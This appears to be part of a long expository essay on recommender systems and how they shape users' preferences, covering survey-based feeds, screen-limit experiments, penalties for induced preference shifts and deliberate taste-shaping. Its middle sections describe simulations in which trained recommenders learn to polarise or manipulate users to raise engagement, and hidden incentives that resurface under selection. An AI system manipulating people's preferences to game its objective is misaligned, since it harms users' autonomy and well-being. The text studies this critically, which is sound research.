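Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on participants' stated preferences. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked one. But almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common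 as before.

That result weakens the hope that reflection will make feeds more open-minded. Some people, on reflection, want to hear from their own side, and following what users endorse gives no grounds for refusing them. The simulation may exaggerate the problem. It could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the reader's opponents, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. But this improvement came from the researchers' idea of a good feed, not from the participants' answers.

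A yes or no about a tweet is also only a stated preference, which may not match what someone would endorse on reflection. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied people's values, which are closer to their lasting commitments. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they compared the self-reported values of 715 American X users, recruited in September and October 2024, with the values expressed in those users' feeds. They used a standard list of 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model to label the posts.

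People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (a perfect match would be 1). The values that X's ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and it varied with the type of engagement:

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
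|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, and X, which weights replies heavily, then shows them more such posts. They did not test this causally, and their data on individual engagement comes from only 149 people. A replication again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04).

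In the table, likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, and most of the mismatch came from replies. A platform could therefore move closer to what its users endorse by changing which actions it counts, without surveying anyone. X has since lowered its weight for replies, though it still counts a reply for more than a like.

Unlike these studies, the screen-limit experiment asked people to give something up for the sake of what they said they valued. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), the working paper behind the 2022 article that Brown cites, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. An app recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the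 next day, so in most cases a person who hit a limit could not lift it that day.

Most people in this group chose to restrict themselves, so their wish to use the apps less was probably more than a flattering answer to a survey. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People in the control group repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, by about 4%, even after a reminder of their recent use.

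A separate part of the experiment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. So using an app less today reduces how much a person wants to use it later. Allcott and colleagues combined this habit effect with the effect of the limits in an economic model, and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 22-minute drop from the limits was measured directly.

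The amount of use caused by self-control problems varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that revisits the experiment, estimates that these problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. A recommender that assumed every heavy user was an unwilling addict would be wrong about many of them. The participants were volunteers, the experiment took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and short-form video has grown enormously since. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues think the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

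### Getting enough answers

Asking 806 volunteers about twenty tweets each is much easier than asking every user about every item. Milli and colleagues worried that even twenty were tiring and used attention checks to exclude careless participants. On a real platform, engagement still influences ranking most, even when a model predicts the missing answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that ranking with the help of surveys about individual items can improve retention. If so, companies have a commercial reason to ask, at least until following the answers reduces viewing time by more than they can accept.

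A trial described by Northwestern University (2026) suggests that a feed can move away from engagement ranking without becoming less enjoyable. Over two months and about 20 million posts, researchers compared an engagement ranking and a chronological feed with a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The redesigned feed showed people less toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform just as much. But the researchers, not the users, decided what to reduce. A feed built from users' own answers might please them more, or it might leave in attacks from their own side, as the simulated Twitter feed did.

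Language models could make it easier for users to say what they want. Brown considers recommenders that users could instruct in ordinary sentences. A single request for fewer celebrity clips on weeknights could cover thousands of items that would need separate questions in a survey. Users would still have to make the effort to ask. Brown cites a 2022 review by Jonathan Stray and colleagues, which found that many people see no value in the controls they already have, though these are mostly crude buttons for seeing less of something.

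## Limit how far the system moves people

A recommender that learns from clicks or questionnaires can influence the clicks and answers it learns from. Some researchers therefore want to limit that influence. They accept that preferences change, but they don't think the recommender should drive the change. On this view, the system can show a viewer more celebrity gossip if she came to love it through her friends, but it shouldn't instill that love in her because gossip fans are easy to keep watching, even if she enjoys every clip.

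### How changing people can raise the score

If a company judges a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, the system can improve its score in two ways, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. It can make better predictions, which is what the company wanted, or its recommendations can change the users so that they become easier to predict. The recommendations may shift individuals' interests or change who uses the system. For example, inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away.

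Engagement creates a similar incentive. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write that some preferences are more profitable than others, because there may be more content to satisfy them and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with lukewarm ones.

Whether a system can learn to exploit this depends on how far ahead its training looks. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which ones bring more reward. A recommender's reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and training aims to maximise

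r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the current recommendation, r₁ is the reward from the next one, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Only the current click matters if γ is 0, but if γ is close to 1, a recommendation that nobody clicks can still increase the total reward by making later clicks more likely.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender system manipulating people's opinions through its recommendations to increase long-run engagement. In the paper's simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. The simulation assumed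 that articles from the opposing side made partisan users favour their own side more, a simplified version of findings from research on polarisation on social media.

The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, which the user rarely clicked. For the rest of the session it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often. Centrists got centrist articles because nothing the recommender showed them changed their preferences.

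An invented example shows how a system can get more clicks by changing a user's preferences. Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If the system showed eight right-wing articles first, those would average only 0.8 clicks. But if they raised the chance of a click on a left-wing article to 60%, the remaining 22 articles, all left-wing, would average 13.2 clicks, for a total of 14.

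In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the polarising strategy got only slightly more clicks than a crude recommender that picked sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one. Yet when they repeated the training, it kept producing the polarising strategy. So a company could end up with a manipulative recommender even where one that didn't manipulate users would have earned it nearly as much. Because the researchers chose how users would react to opposing articles, the simulation shows only that a system can find and exploit such a reaction if it exists.

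Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how Pinterest trains its feed for long-term engagement. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked for behaviour that predicted a rise to at least three days a week over the next two weeks. About 4% made that change. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth were good predictors, while skimming many posts was not. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for recommendations that lead to further valuable actions in the same session, and its tests on live users found higher engagement and retention.

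This reward depends on more than the immediate click, so a live product has at least some incentive to influence what people do next. But Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the system changed anyone's tastes, and better recommendations could explain the whole gain.

### Why short-sighted training is not enough

The simplest remedy is to set γ, the weight on future rewards, to 0, so that the system isn't rewarded for changing what a user will want later. Krueger and colleagues argue that this may only hide the incentive. Influencing users would still raise later scores, and a change elsewhere in the training process can bring the incentive back.

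Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A short-sighted learner should never cooperate, and simple ones almost never did. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these programs did cooperate, partly because those that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied more often. A company does something similar if it tries several short-sighted recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the best monthly figures.

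In a simulated news service, the copying method learned to predict clicks sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy stayed long enough to benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

Short-sighted systems can also change people without any incentive to do so, as they did in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. An earlier version of Carroll and colleagues' paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), concludes that designers should build capable systems and train them explicitly to avoid unwanted shifts, rather than limit them by making them short-sighted. Looking ahead also has legitimate uses, such as choosing a first jazz album that will make the second easier to enjoy.

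### Predicting the effect of a new recommender

Carroll and colleagues argue that anyone who chooses a recommender also chooses how to influence its users, intentionally or not. They want designers to estimate that influence before release, using platforms' existing records of what they showed people and what people chose.

Preferences don't appear in these records, so the method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues represent both an item, x, and a user's preferences, u, as lists of numbers. The value of the item to the user is the product x·u, which is large when the two lists match. The probability that the user picks a certain type of item is then proportional to

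(the share of the feed made up of such items) × e^(β x·u)

The number β sets how consistently the user's choices follow their preferences. At 0, the user picks at random from the feed. At high values, the user almost always picks the best match.

The method then works as follows:

1. A neural network takes in a user's history, meaning the items shown and chosen so far, and estimates the user's current preferences.
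2. The formula turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will choose next.
3. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.
4. To try out a new recommender, the computer lets it pick a feed, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats. The average of many such runs shows where people's preferences would probably go.

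This method learns from data how preferences change, whereas in most earlier simulations researchers wrote those rules themselves. Someone still has to write the formula for how people choose, and if it is wrong, the estimates may be wrong too. In tests with a somewhat inaccurate formula, the estimates were still fairly good. That formula also predicted choices less well, so designers could notice the problem by checking its predictions.

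Existing users pose a further difficulty because the current system has already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate people's initial preferences from their later behaviour, and a third to estimate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The third network's estimates were generally less accurate than the forecasts.

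### Safe shifts

A forecast of how people would change doesn't show whether the change would be bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few kinds of change that they trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define a bad change.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a departure. The other is "natural preference shifts", the changes that would happen without the system's interference. Ideally, this would mean the way a person's tastes would develop if they could see and consider everything available. Nobody can do that, so Carroll and colleagues substitute the preferences a person would develop if the feed picked items at random.

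To measure the distance from a baseline, they take the items a user chose under the recommender and ask how much the same items would have been worth to that user with the safe preferences:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and sₜ is the safe preferences. E is the average over possible outcomes, and Σₜ sums over the steps. D is small if the user would have valued the same items just as much with the preferences they would otherwise have had.

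The penalised system maximises engagement minus a multiple of each of the two distances. With some rearranging, this becomes a weighted sum of three values for each chosen item:

xₜ·uₜ + a(xₜ·u₀) + b(xₜ·nₜ)

The user's initial preferences are u₀, and nₜ is the preferences they would have had by now with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues set both weights, a and b, to 1. An item therefore has to suit the user as she is, as she was and as she would have been with a random feed. In an invented example, the viewer could be shown either of two videos:

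| Value of the video to the viewer | Gossip clip | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| As she was at the start | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| As she would be with a random feed | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.9 |

A system that maximises engagement shows her the gossip clip, and the penalised system shows her the documentary. The clip's distance from her initial preferences is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, while the documentary's is −0.1.

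### A test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so that they could check the estimates against known preferences. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and users started near 130°. Users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80° and most consistently near 270°, which made users at 270° the most profitable. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers used 7,500 sequences of ten choices for training and another 2,500 to check the results.

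The researchers deliberately built this setting so that manipulation would pay. The long-horizon system without a penalty drove users far from their initial preferences and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree, and with the penalty, the long-horizon system kept users much closer to the baselines. The table gives the average totals per user:

| System | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
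|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Users of the unpenalised long-horizon system ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty fixed this but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it is 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. Compared with the ordinary short-sighted system, the loss is about 8%.

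The penalised system was trained to maximise this sum, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows only that the training worked. Whether the users were better off depends on whether the baselines are good.

These systems learned by interacting directly with the simulated users. A real company could hardly train an unfinished, possibly manipulative system on the public, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training with the model they had learned from the records. The results were similar, with the penalty lowering engagement from 6.40 to 5.48 and raising the sum from 3.36 to 15.52.

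A company also couldn't calculate these sums directly, because it wouldn't know its users' true preferences. When the learned model was also used for scoring, the penalised system scored 15.15, close to its true figure, but the unpenalised system scored 7.17, more than twice its true figure. These estimates ranked the two systems correctly but made the worse one look much safer than it was.

The records were also unusually well suited to the task. Half of them came from a system that showed a random mix of items 80% of the time, which is close to the random feed the model later had to simulate. A real platform's records come mostly from a feed ranked by engagement. Carroll and colleagues hope that such records would cover many different recommenders, which would partly make up for the difference.

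### The problem of choosing a baseline

The random feed also moved people in this simulation, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' model. It shifted most users from around 130° towards 80°, so the "natural" preferences differed from the ones people would have kept if left alone.

On a real platform, a random feed would draw on whatever people upload, which depends on what is cheap to make and what the existing ranking rewards. If half of all new videos were gossip, half of the feed would be too. Most viewers would soon give up on it, so it's hard to imagine the tastes of someone who had watched it for a year, let alone estimate them. Carroll and colleagues defend it only as an approximation. A random feed has some influence, but no system is choosing the items to achieve a goal.

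Initial preferences are a clearer baseline, but people don't benefit from being held to their old tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a related proposal, in which the designer builds a model of what a user likes and rewards the recommender for the engagement that the model predicts, whatever the user does. Changing the user then doesn't increase the reward. But if she develops an interest in politics on her own, the recommender will keep showing her very little of it. Updating the model would solve this, but the updated model would also include any changes that the recommender had caused.

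Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" baseline and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are. Partly for this reason, they combine several measures. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because initial preferences keep the same weight however long ago they were formed. If a woman of thirty joined a platform at fourteen and the measures had equal weights, a third of her score would depend on what she liked at fourteen.

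Krueger and colleagues prefer to avoid penalties of this kind. They distinguish a system that has no incentive to change people's preferences from one that has an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often better, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. According to Ashton and Franklin, Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that a recommender has no incentive to change a user's preferences if it serves the ones the user would have had without ever using it. But this again requires estimating what would have happened without the system.

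Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system's influence departs from that of a reference system, and they say the right reference depends on the context. A social network could use a chronological feed of the accounts a person follows, which it can run and measure. That feed favours whoever posts most often, so it isn't neutral either.

### Changes that people welcome

Ashton and Franklin say that penalising the wrong kinds of shift is a promising idea, but that Carroll and colleagues carried it out badly because their method also penalises welcome changes. Suppose the two columns of the invented example were swapped, so that the viewer started out preferring gossip, hoped to acquire a taste for documentaries, and has now done so with the recommender's help. With the same numbers, the penalised system would steer her back to gossip. Ashton and Franklin consider this a harm in itself,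 because it could trap people in preferences they want to leave behind.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes because their list of safe shifts is incomplete. They treat a large distance as a reason to investigate further. A designer could also lengthen the list, for example by counting a shift towards documentaries as safe if the viewer says she would like to enjoy them more.

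This answers much of the objection, but the system then depends on what people say they want, and asking them is difficult. It also helps only those who know in advance how they would like to change. Ellie House, the journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify made certain recommendations, could not have listed that beforehand. This trade-off may be unavoidable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible goals for an AI system and finds that each can either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

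The objections are weaker against measuring shifts than against penalising them automatically. If a new ranking is forecast to move a million people's political views in the same direction, the company should want to know before releasing it, even if the baseline is imperfect and some of those people would welcome the change. An automatic penalty affects what each viewer is shown, so it requires a much more precise idea of which changes are good for that person.

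### Beyond simulation

Nobody seems to have published a test of Carroll and colleagues' method on real users, but a recent field experiment suggests a practical difficulty. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a real service that temporarily showed people more celebrity-related content than usual in its feed. The effects outlasted the change because the system had learned from people's responses.

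If people watch more gossip after such a change, they may have acquired a new taste, or the system may have revealed one they already had. A penalty would make sense only in the first case. Applying it correctly would require a model that can use records of what people saw and chose to distinguish the two cases.

Users could also limit the system's influence themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models this mathematically, with opinions on an issue ranging from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). A user starts at −1, and the platform keeps showing articles at 1. If the user always clicks, the opinion eventually settles at

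η × (−1) + (1 − η) × 1

where η is the weight that the original opinion keeps. With η = 0.4, for example, the user ends up at 0.2, slightly in favour. A user who clicks less and less returns to −1 but gets little out of the platform. One who adjusts how often to click according to how far the opinion has moved can stay within a chosen limit and still read a moderate number of articles. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to social networks and works out when users would prefer this adaptive strategy to a fixed one, even though it means consuming less content.

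The users in these models know how far their tastes have shifted and how far they are willing to let them shift, but someone whose taste for gossip has grown a little every week for a year may not know either.

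## Shape preferences on purpose, within limits

Limits can reduce a recommender's influence on what people want, but some influence will remain, and designers could use it to benefit people. On this view, designers should decide which tastes a system encourages and accept rules about how it does so. A video service might introduce a viewer to documentaries a few minutes at a time because its staff think they will enrich her life, even though gossip videos would keep her watching longer.

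Other institutions already cultivate people's tastes, and few people object. Teachers assign novels that few pupils would pick for themselves, librarians display books they admire, and public broadcasters schedule concerts and science programmes alongside quiz shows. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea back to Aristotle, who thought that moral education should shape people's desires through habit. They add that public-health bodies consider it legitimate to try to change people's desire to smoke.

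### From unavoidable influence to deliberate influence

The case for extending this practice to recommenders has five steps:

1. Any way of selecting and ordering items influences what some users come to want.
2. A recommender has to select and order items somehow, so its designers can't avoid influencing users' tastes.
3. If the designers don't choose a direction for this influence, the system's target, usually engagement, will determine it.
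4. A direction chosen with users' interests in mind would be better for them than one that results from pursuing engagement.
5. Designers should therefore choose the direction deliberately.

Kanwal and Tran defend the starting point with research on how tools and media direct attention. They conclude that every design makes some actions easier and others harder, so none is neutral. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, cite psychological evidence that even trivial features of a situation can affect people's choices, though they note that other researchers dispute many of the individual findings. They call it naive to think the self is insulated from outside influence. Frankfurt's theory allows for such influence, since a motive that came from outside can still be a person's own if she endorses it.

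The first step is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how large the influence is. It holds whether a feed alters someone's taste for a week or remakes it over ten years. If the typical effect is small, an engagement target does little damage, and deliberate shaping may not achieve much either.

The third step leaves out the option of reducing the influence. Some influence is unavoidable, but designers can still build recommenders that have less of it. Deliberate shaping may even increase the total, because a system rewarded for moving people towards documentaries will search for whatever moves each person most. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender rewarded for clicks learned to polarise users, and one rewarded for changing tastes would be rewarded more directly for finding such methods.

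The fourth step depends on who the designers are and how much they know about the people they want to improve. Even if that step is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because someone else, such as the users or a public body, could choose the direction. Teachers work for a few hours a day from a curriculum that parents can read, and they answer to a school, whereas a feed can shape each person differently and in private for as long as they keep the app. The comparison with teachers supports shaping only under conditions similar to theirs.

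The argument works best against companies that call engagement ranking neutral. They have also chosen a direction, even if unthinkingly, and they owe users a reason for it.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* is an attempt to say which kinds of influence a system may have. It covers AI systems in general, with recommenders as one example. At each step t, the framework keeps track of:

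- xₜ, the state of the world, including the user's circumstances
- θₜ, the user's preferences at several levels, from passing wants to lasting values (Jiang and colleagues used θ for the system's model instead)
- bₜ, the user's beliefs about the world
- aₜ, the system's action, such as recommending a clip
- mₜ, the way the system presents options and asks for input, such as autoplay or a "not interested" button

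All five affect the next state of the world and the user's next preferences and beliefs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the standard of success stays fixed outside the process, but here the user's preferences are part of the state that the system's actions change. Kanwal and Tran separate aₜ from mₜ because an algorithm learns to choose the clips, while people design the buttons and the autoplay. With the two separated, a company could ask which had changed its users.

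The system tries to raise the user's estimated well-being over a whole period, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these meta-preferences. The term has a different sense here, because designers derive the constraints from research and their own value judgements, not from what a user says about her preferences.

The first constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between the levels of a person's preferences:

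Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D measures how strongly the levels disagree in the user's current situation, sₜ, which combines her circumstances and beliefs. As before, γ sets the weight of later steps, and ε is the total conflict the designer will tolerate.

Suppose the viewer's passing wants would lead her to pick gossip on 80% of evenings, while her idea of herself as a curious person would lead her to pick it on 20%. If D is the gap between the two, it is 0.6, and the total over 30 evenings with γ = 1 is 18. A designer who allows a total of at most 15 has to reduce the gap to 0.5. The system could satisfy this constraint by finding documentaries that are easy to enjoy when tired, so that her wants favour gossip on only 70% of evenings. It could satisfy it equally well by persuading her that curiosity is overrated, so that her idea of herself favours gossip on 30%.

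Kanwal and Tran seem to prefer the first kind of solution. They give the example of someone who works to support a family but whose job has begun to undermine family life, and suggest revising the work goal, since it serves the deeper commitment to family. Their formula doesn't include this preference. It also counts conflict the user had before joining the platform. And it could penalise the beginning of a welcome change, since a viewer who has just begun to care about documentaries is more torn than one who is content with gossip.

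Reflective endorsement, the second constraint, concerns how people later judge what happened to them:

D(τ; θ(T)) < ε

Here τ is everything that happened up to the final step, T, and θ(T) is the user's preferences at that point. D is large if, by those preferences, she would rather have had a different course of events that was readily available. It would count against the system if a viewer enjoyed every gossip clip but regretted the year she spent on them, and in its favour if she struggled through difficult documentaries and was glad she did.

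The system may have caused the viewer's endorsement, as with Ashton and Franklin's meta-preferences, so she may regret nothing after a year of gossip. The result also depends on when someone asks her, since she may feel differently the next morning than five years later. Kanwal and Tran use a single date for simplicity, but mention that designers could require endorsement over a longer period.

The other constraints make it harder for a system to manufacture approval. Bounded influence compares the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a reference system:

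d(E[θₜ under the system], E[θₜ under the reference]) ≤ δ

The distance, d, has to stay below δ at every step, and its sum over all steps has to stay within an overall limit. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the reference. Because the formula compares averages, a feed that was equally likely to push someone to either political extreme might show no departure from the reference.

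Epistemic integrity applies to factual beliefs that affect what people want:

E[error in bₜ₊₁] ≤ error in bₜ

If the viewer avoids documentaries because she thinks they all last three hours, the system must not strengthen that belief, and it may correct it. Kanwal and Tran found earlier that students based some of their educational preferences on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting the theories changed the preferences. The constraint covers only factual errors, so a system may not use it to justify correcting someone's morals.

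The last constraint is empowerment under uncertainty. The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour actions that keep her options open. This constraint has no formula of its own in the paper, but researchers usually measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next.

Kanwal and Tran present a framework but don't test it, even in simulation. They leave open how to measure the distances, how much conflict or influence to tolerate and which reference to use, so a company could satisfy every constraint by setting loose limits. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where a person's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. Deliberate shaping is easiest to defend in these cases, but it might require relaxing the framework's limit on influence.

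### Recommenders for self-actualisation

Other researchers have started from self-actualisation, a single aim that is easier to build into a product. Guesmi, Siepmann and colleagues define this psychological term as striving towards one's full potential and achieving higher goals in life. Knijnenburg, Sivakumar and Wilkinson (2016), in *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization*, proposed recommenders that help people develop, explore and understand their own preferences. In a passage quoted in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), they say they want people to have "a strong sense of determination of having selected the right path" rather than choose the easiest option.

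This is a modest form of shaping, in which the designer decides that users should explore and reflect but leaves the direction to them. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) describes such systems as ones that would support users "instead of replacing them" in making decisions. This approach still isn't neutral, because some people are happy with their tastes and don't want an app to help them grow. A follow-up paper, *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization*, proposes a trial on the grounds that ordinary personalisation may narrow people's perspectives and make them complacent.

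*Reading news with a purpose* (Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to news. Readers had two possible goals, broadening their horizons or discovering the unexplored. According to *RS4Good*, the goal participants stated influenced what they intended to read. Intending to read an article about farming is far from being interested in farming, but the result suggests that people will follow a goal once a system lets them express it.

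*RS4Good* points out that many European public broadcasters have a service mandate, so their recommenders may pursue aims other than matching each person's taste. For example, a broadcaster might recommend coverage of a local election to someone who has only ever clicked on sport. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists a similar value, keeping users informed about topics they care about "or might care about". Past clicks are poor evidence of what someone might come to care about, so an editor has to judge.

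Readers may not welcome a news feed designed for diversity. Many of the Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed wanted to see less from political opponents, and such a feed would overrule that preference. Its designers can argue that people who vote in the same elections should hear one another's case, a reason that doesn't depend on the reader's own good. That makes promoting diversity in news less paternalistic than trying to improve someone's taste in entertainment, though readers might resent both.

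### Trials with unfamiliar music

Deliberate changes of taste are relatively safe to test in music, and streaming services keep some record of the results. *Personalized recommendations for music genre exploration* is based on the observation that listeners sometimes want to develop new preferences and could use a recommender as a guide. Its participants chose a new genre and compared ways of being introduced to it.

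Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, describe a single-session trial they had published the year before. People tended to choose genres close to their existing taste, but they chose more distant ones when those were listed first. The order had less effect on participants who were more engaged with music. Participants rated their playlists without having used them over time, and the trial did not measure whether their tastes had changed.

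The 2022 trial lasted six weeks. Liang and Willemsen paid active Spotify users £1 for each of four short sessions. In the first, participants picked one of 13 genres from a list with the most distant genres at the top, and classical music was the most popular choice. They then received a playlist to listen to for a week. The system scored each song by

w × (match with the listener's taste) + (1 − w) × (match with typical songs of the genre)

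and a random draw determined whether a participant's first playlist used a w of 0.2 or 0.8. From the second session on, participants could change w themselves with a slider. Altogether, 338 people completed at least two sessions, and 251 completed all four.

The first playlist influenced where people set the slider in the second session, but the effect then faded. On average, participants ended up near 0.6, whichever playlist they had started with. They also listened less over time. About 86% said they had played the first playlist at least twice, compared with 55% for the third.

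By the last session, participants' most-played Spotify tracks had moved slightly closer to their chosen genre, by 0.034 on a measure whose values mostly lay between 0 and 1. The shift was smaller for people who used Spotify almost every day, and larger for people whose first playlist contained more typical songs. So the initial nudge still seemed to have some effect on what people played, though it no longer affected the slider.

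Liang and Willemsen caution that they can't tell whether the tool caused the overall shift. Every participant used it, so there was no comparison group. The random draw makes it more likely that the first playlist caused the difference between the two groups. But Liang and Willemsen had asked participants to play these songs on Spotify, so the most-played tracks may partly reflect those instructions. The trial also ended with that measurement, so we don't know whether anyone kept listening to classical music afterward.

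Another long-running study, *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), recommended electronic music to people, most of whom did not know it. It suggests that varied recommendations could make such listeners more willing to explore.

How quickly a system introduces people to a new genre may matter more than the playlist it starts with. In *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose 20 songs they enjoyed and a genre they wanted to get to know. Their system linked each song in a large catalogue to the ten most similar ones, then found chains of songs leading from each person's favourites to the new genre. Participants moved along these chains in six steps of 20 songs each, over up to 14 days.

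In one version, the system also learned which chains suited the listener. For each chain, it started with an estimated probability of 0.5 that she would like the songs. One like raised that chain's estimate to 0.67. It also raised the estimates for other chains, depending on how similar their songs were, so a chain with a similarity of 0.5 rose to 0.6. The table compares this version with small steps along randomly chosen chains, and with a group that got songs from the new genre immediately.

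| Average result | Straight to the new genre | Small steps | Small steps with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Songs liked, out of 120 | 14 | 42 | 48 |
| Share of new-genre songs liked | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Final liking for the genre, out of 7 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The total number of likes almost automatically favours small steps, because the early songs resemble ones the listener already enjoys. The last two rows are better evidence that gradual introductions work. The benefit of adding feedback remains uncertain, because the study had only 21 participants, some of them employees of the music video company that supplied the data.

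If small steps can lead listeners to a genre they have chosen, a company can probably use the same method to steer them towards a genre it wants them to hear. A gradual change is harder to notice than a sudden one. *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) proposes a more open approach, in which streaming services use song introductions to encourage exploration. An introduction can give listeners a reason to try a song, and they can decide whether the reason is good.

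### Paternalism and profit

Mill's objection to paternalism is especially strong when applied to taste. A doctor and a smoker can agree that lung cancer is bad, but people have no similar agreement that documentaries are better than gossip.

A defender could reply that the viewer will be grateful once her taste has changed. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish between whether a person acts autonomously and whether others respect her right to make her own decisions. If the viewer comes to endorse her love of documentaries, she may be acting autonomously when she watches them. The company may still have wronged her by deciding for her, even if she is grateful. Bonicalzi and colleagues are more favourable to systems that help people act on interests they already have, as a health recommender might.

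Commercial motives make the problem worse. Bonicalzi and colleagues write that most recommenders tend to serve third parties by increasing sales or creating new needs, which can conflict with users' own goals. They also warn that a system can win trust by personalising its suggestions until people feel that it understands them. A streaming service could claim to be broadening its listeners' horizons while steering them towards music that costs it less in royalties, and listeners couldn't detect this from the songs alone. A company that means well could publish its aim and stick to it when viewing time falls, but few users would be able to check whether it had stuck to it.

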